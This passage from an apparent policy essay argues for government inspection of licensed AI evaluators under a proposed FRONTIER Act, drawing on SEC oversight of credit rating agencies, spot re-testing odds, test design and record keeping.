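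Lawsuits would add little pressure, since the FRONTIER Act shields licensed evaluators from claims over a catastrophe unless they are guilty of wilful misconduct. A reasonable argument for this protection is that evaluators are small compared with the damage a model could do, and might otherwise refuse to test the riskiest models. But it makes inspection more important, because an evaluator that was merely careless would have little to fear from the courts.

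### What an AI inspector could copy

Annual examinations are worth copying. The FRONTIER Act's licensing provisions set no schedule for examining evaluators, although Commerce could add one by regulation. The bill requires the Government Accountability Office to report each year on how independent the evaluators are, but a study of the whole market would not identify a single evaluator that had started to lower its standards. Since models change often, examiners should also visit evaluators after major model releases.

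The SEC's follow-up is also worth copying, because agencies seem to fix most of what its examiners criticise. The FRONTIER Act already includes something similar for developers, who would have 14 days to say how they would respond to an evaluator's recommendations. The evaluator would then have seven days to judge whether the response was adequate. An inspector could hold evaluators to similar deadlines.

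There is less reason to copy the SEC's practice of leaving agencies' names out of its reports. With so few AI evaluators, readers would often guess which one a finding concerned, and might guess wrong. An inspector could still let evaluators respond before it publishes a finding, and leave out details that would help someone misuse a model.

These measures would do much less good if inspectors could check only whether evaluators followed their own procedures. An evaluator could then use a weak test, document it perfectly and pass every examination, just as a rating agency can with a lenient methodology.

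### Whether inspectors may repeat tests

If an evaluator reports 200 test results and ten are wrong, an inspector who repeats a random 10% of the tests has about a 66% chance of catching at least one error. Repeating 20%, the share of readings that colleges rechecked in Gujarat, raises the chance to about 90%. An evaluator that expected such checks would have a strong reason to do the work properly.

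Repeating an evaluator's test exactly would catch false reports and careless work, but not a badly designed test. If the evaluator's instructions to the model were too poor to reveal a dangerous ability, the inspector would get the same reassuring result. Inspectors therefore need the freedom to change the instructions, give the model more time or try a different test.

The FRONTIER Act partly provides for this. Commerce could order an extra assessment at any time to "reproduce or validate" earlier findings, but the bill does not require a different evaluator to do it. Asking the original evaluator would be a bit like asking a rating agency to confirm its own rating. Brundage and colleagues suggest a better version, in which a separate auditor with the same access repeats the work.

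The arguments for keeping the SEC out of rating methodologies also apply to AI evaluation, where there are similar risks of false confidence and of every evaluator adopting the same flawed test. Governments also buy AI systems and want their own countries' companies to succeed. Repeating tests would give more people access to valuable secrets.

These are good reasons not to let inspectors dictate methods. They are weaker objections to repeating a test, because an inspector can report that they could not reproduce a result without telling the evaluator which test to use next. The objections are more convincing for judgements about whether a risk is acceptable, because a second assessment is then largely another opinion, as it is with a rating. In those cases, the inspector should have to explain why the evaluator's reasoning was unsound.

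An inspectorate would also need people who can run the tests. Brundage and colleagues doubt that most governments can hire and keep enough of them, which is partly why they prefer private auditors under public oversight. But the UK government has built a sizeable team at its AI Security Institute, and spot checks need fewer people than evaluating every model from scratch.

Inspectors may also find that the model no longer exists in the form the evaluator tested. The FRONTIER Act would make developers and evaluators keep each report and its supporting materials for five years, but it does not explicitly require anyone to keep the tested version of the model. Without that version, an inspector could not tell whether the evaluator had made a mistake or the developer had changed the model, so Germer's complaint about missing records applies here too.
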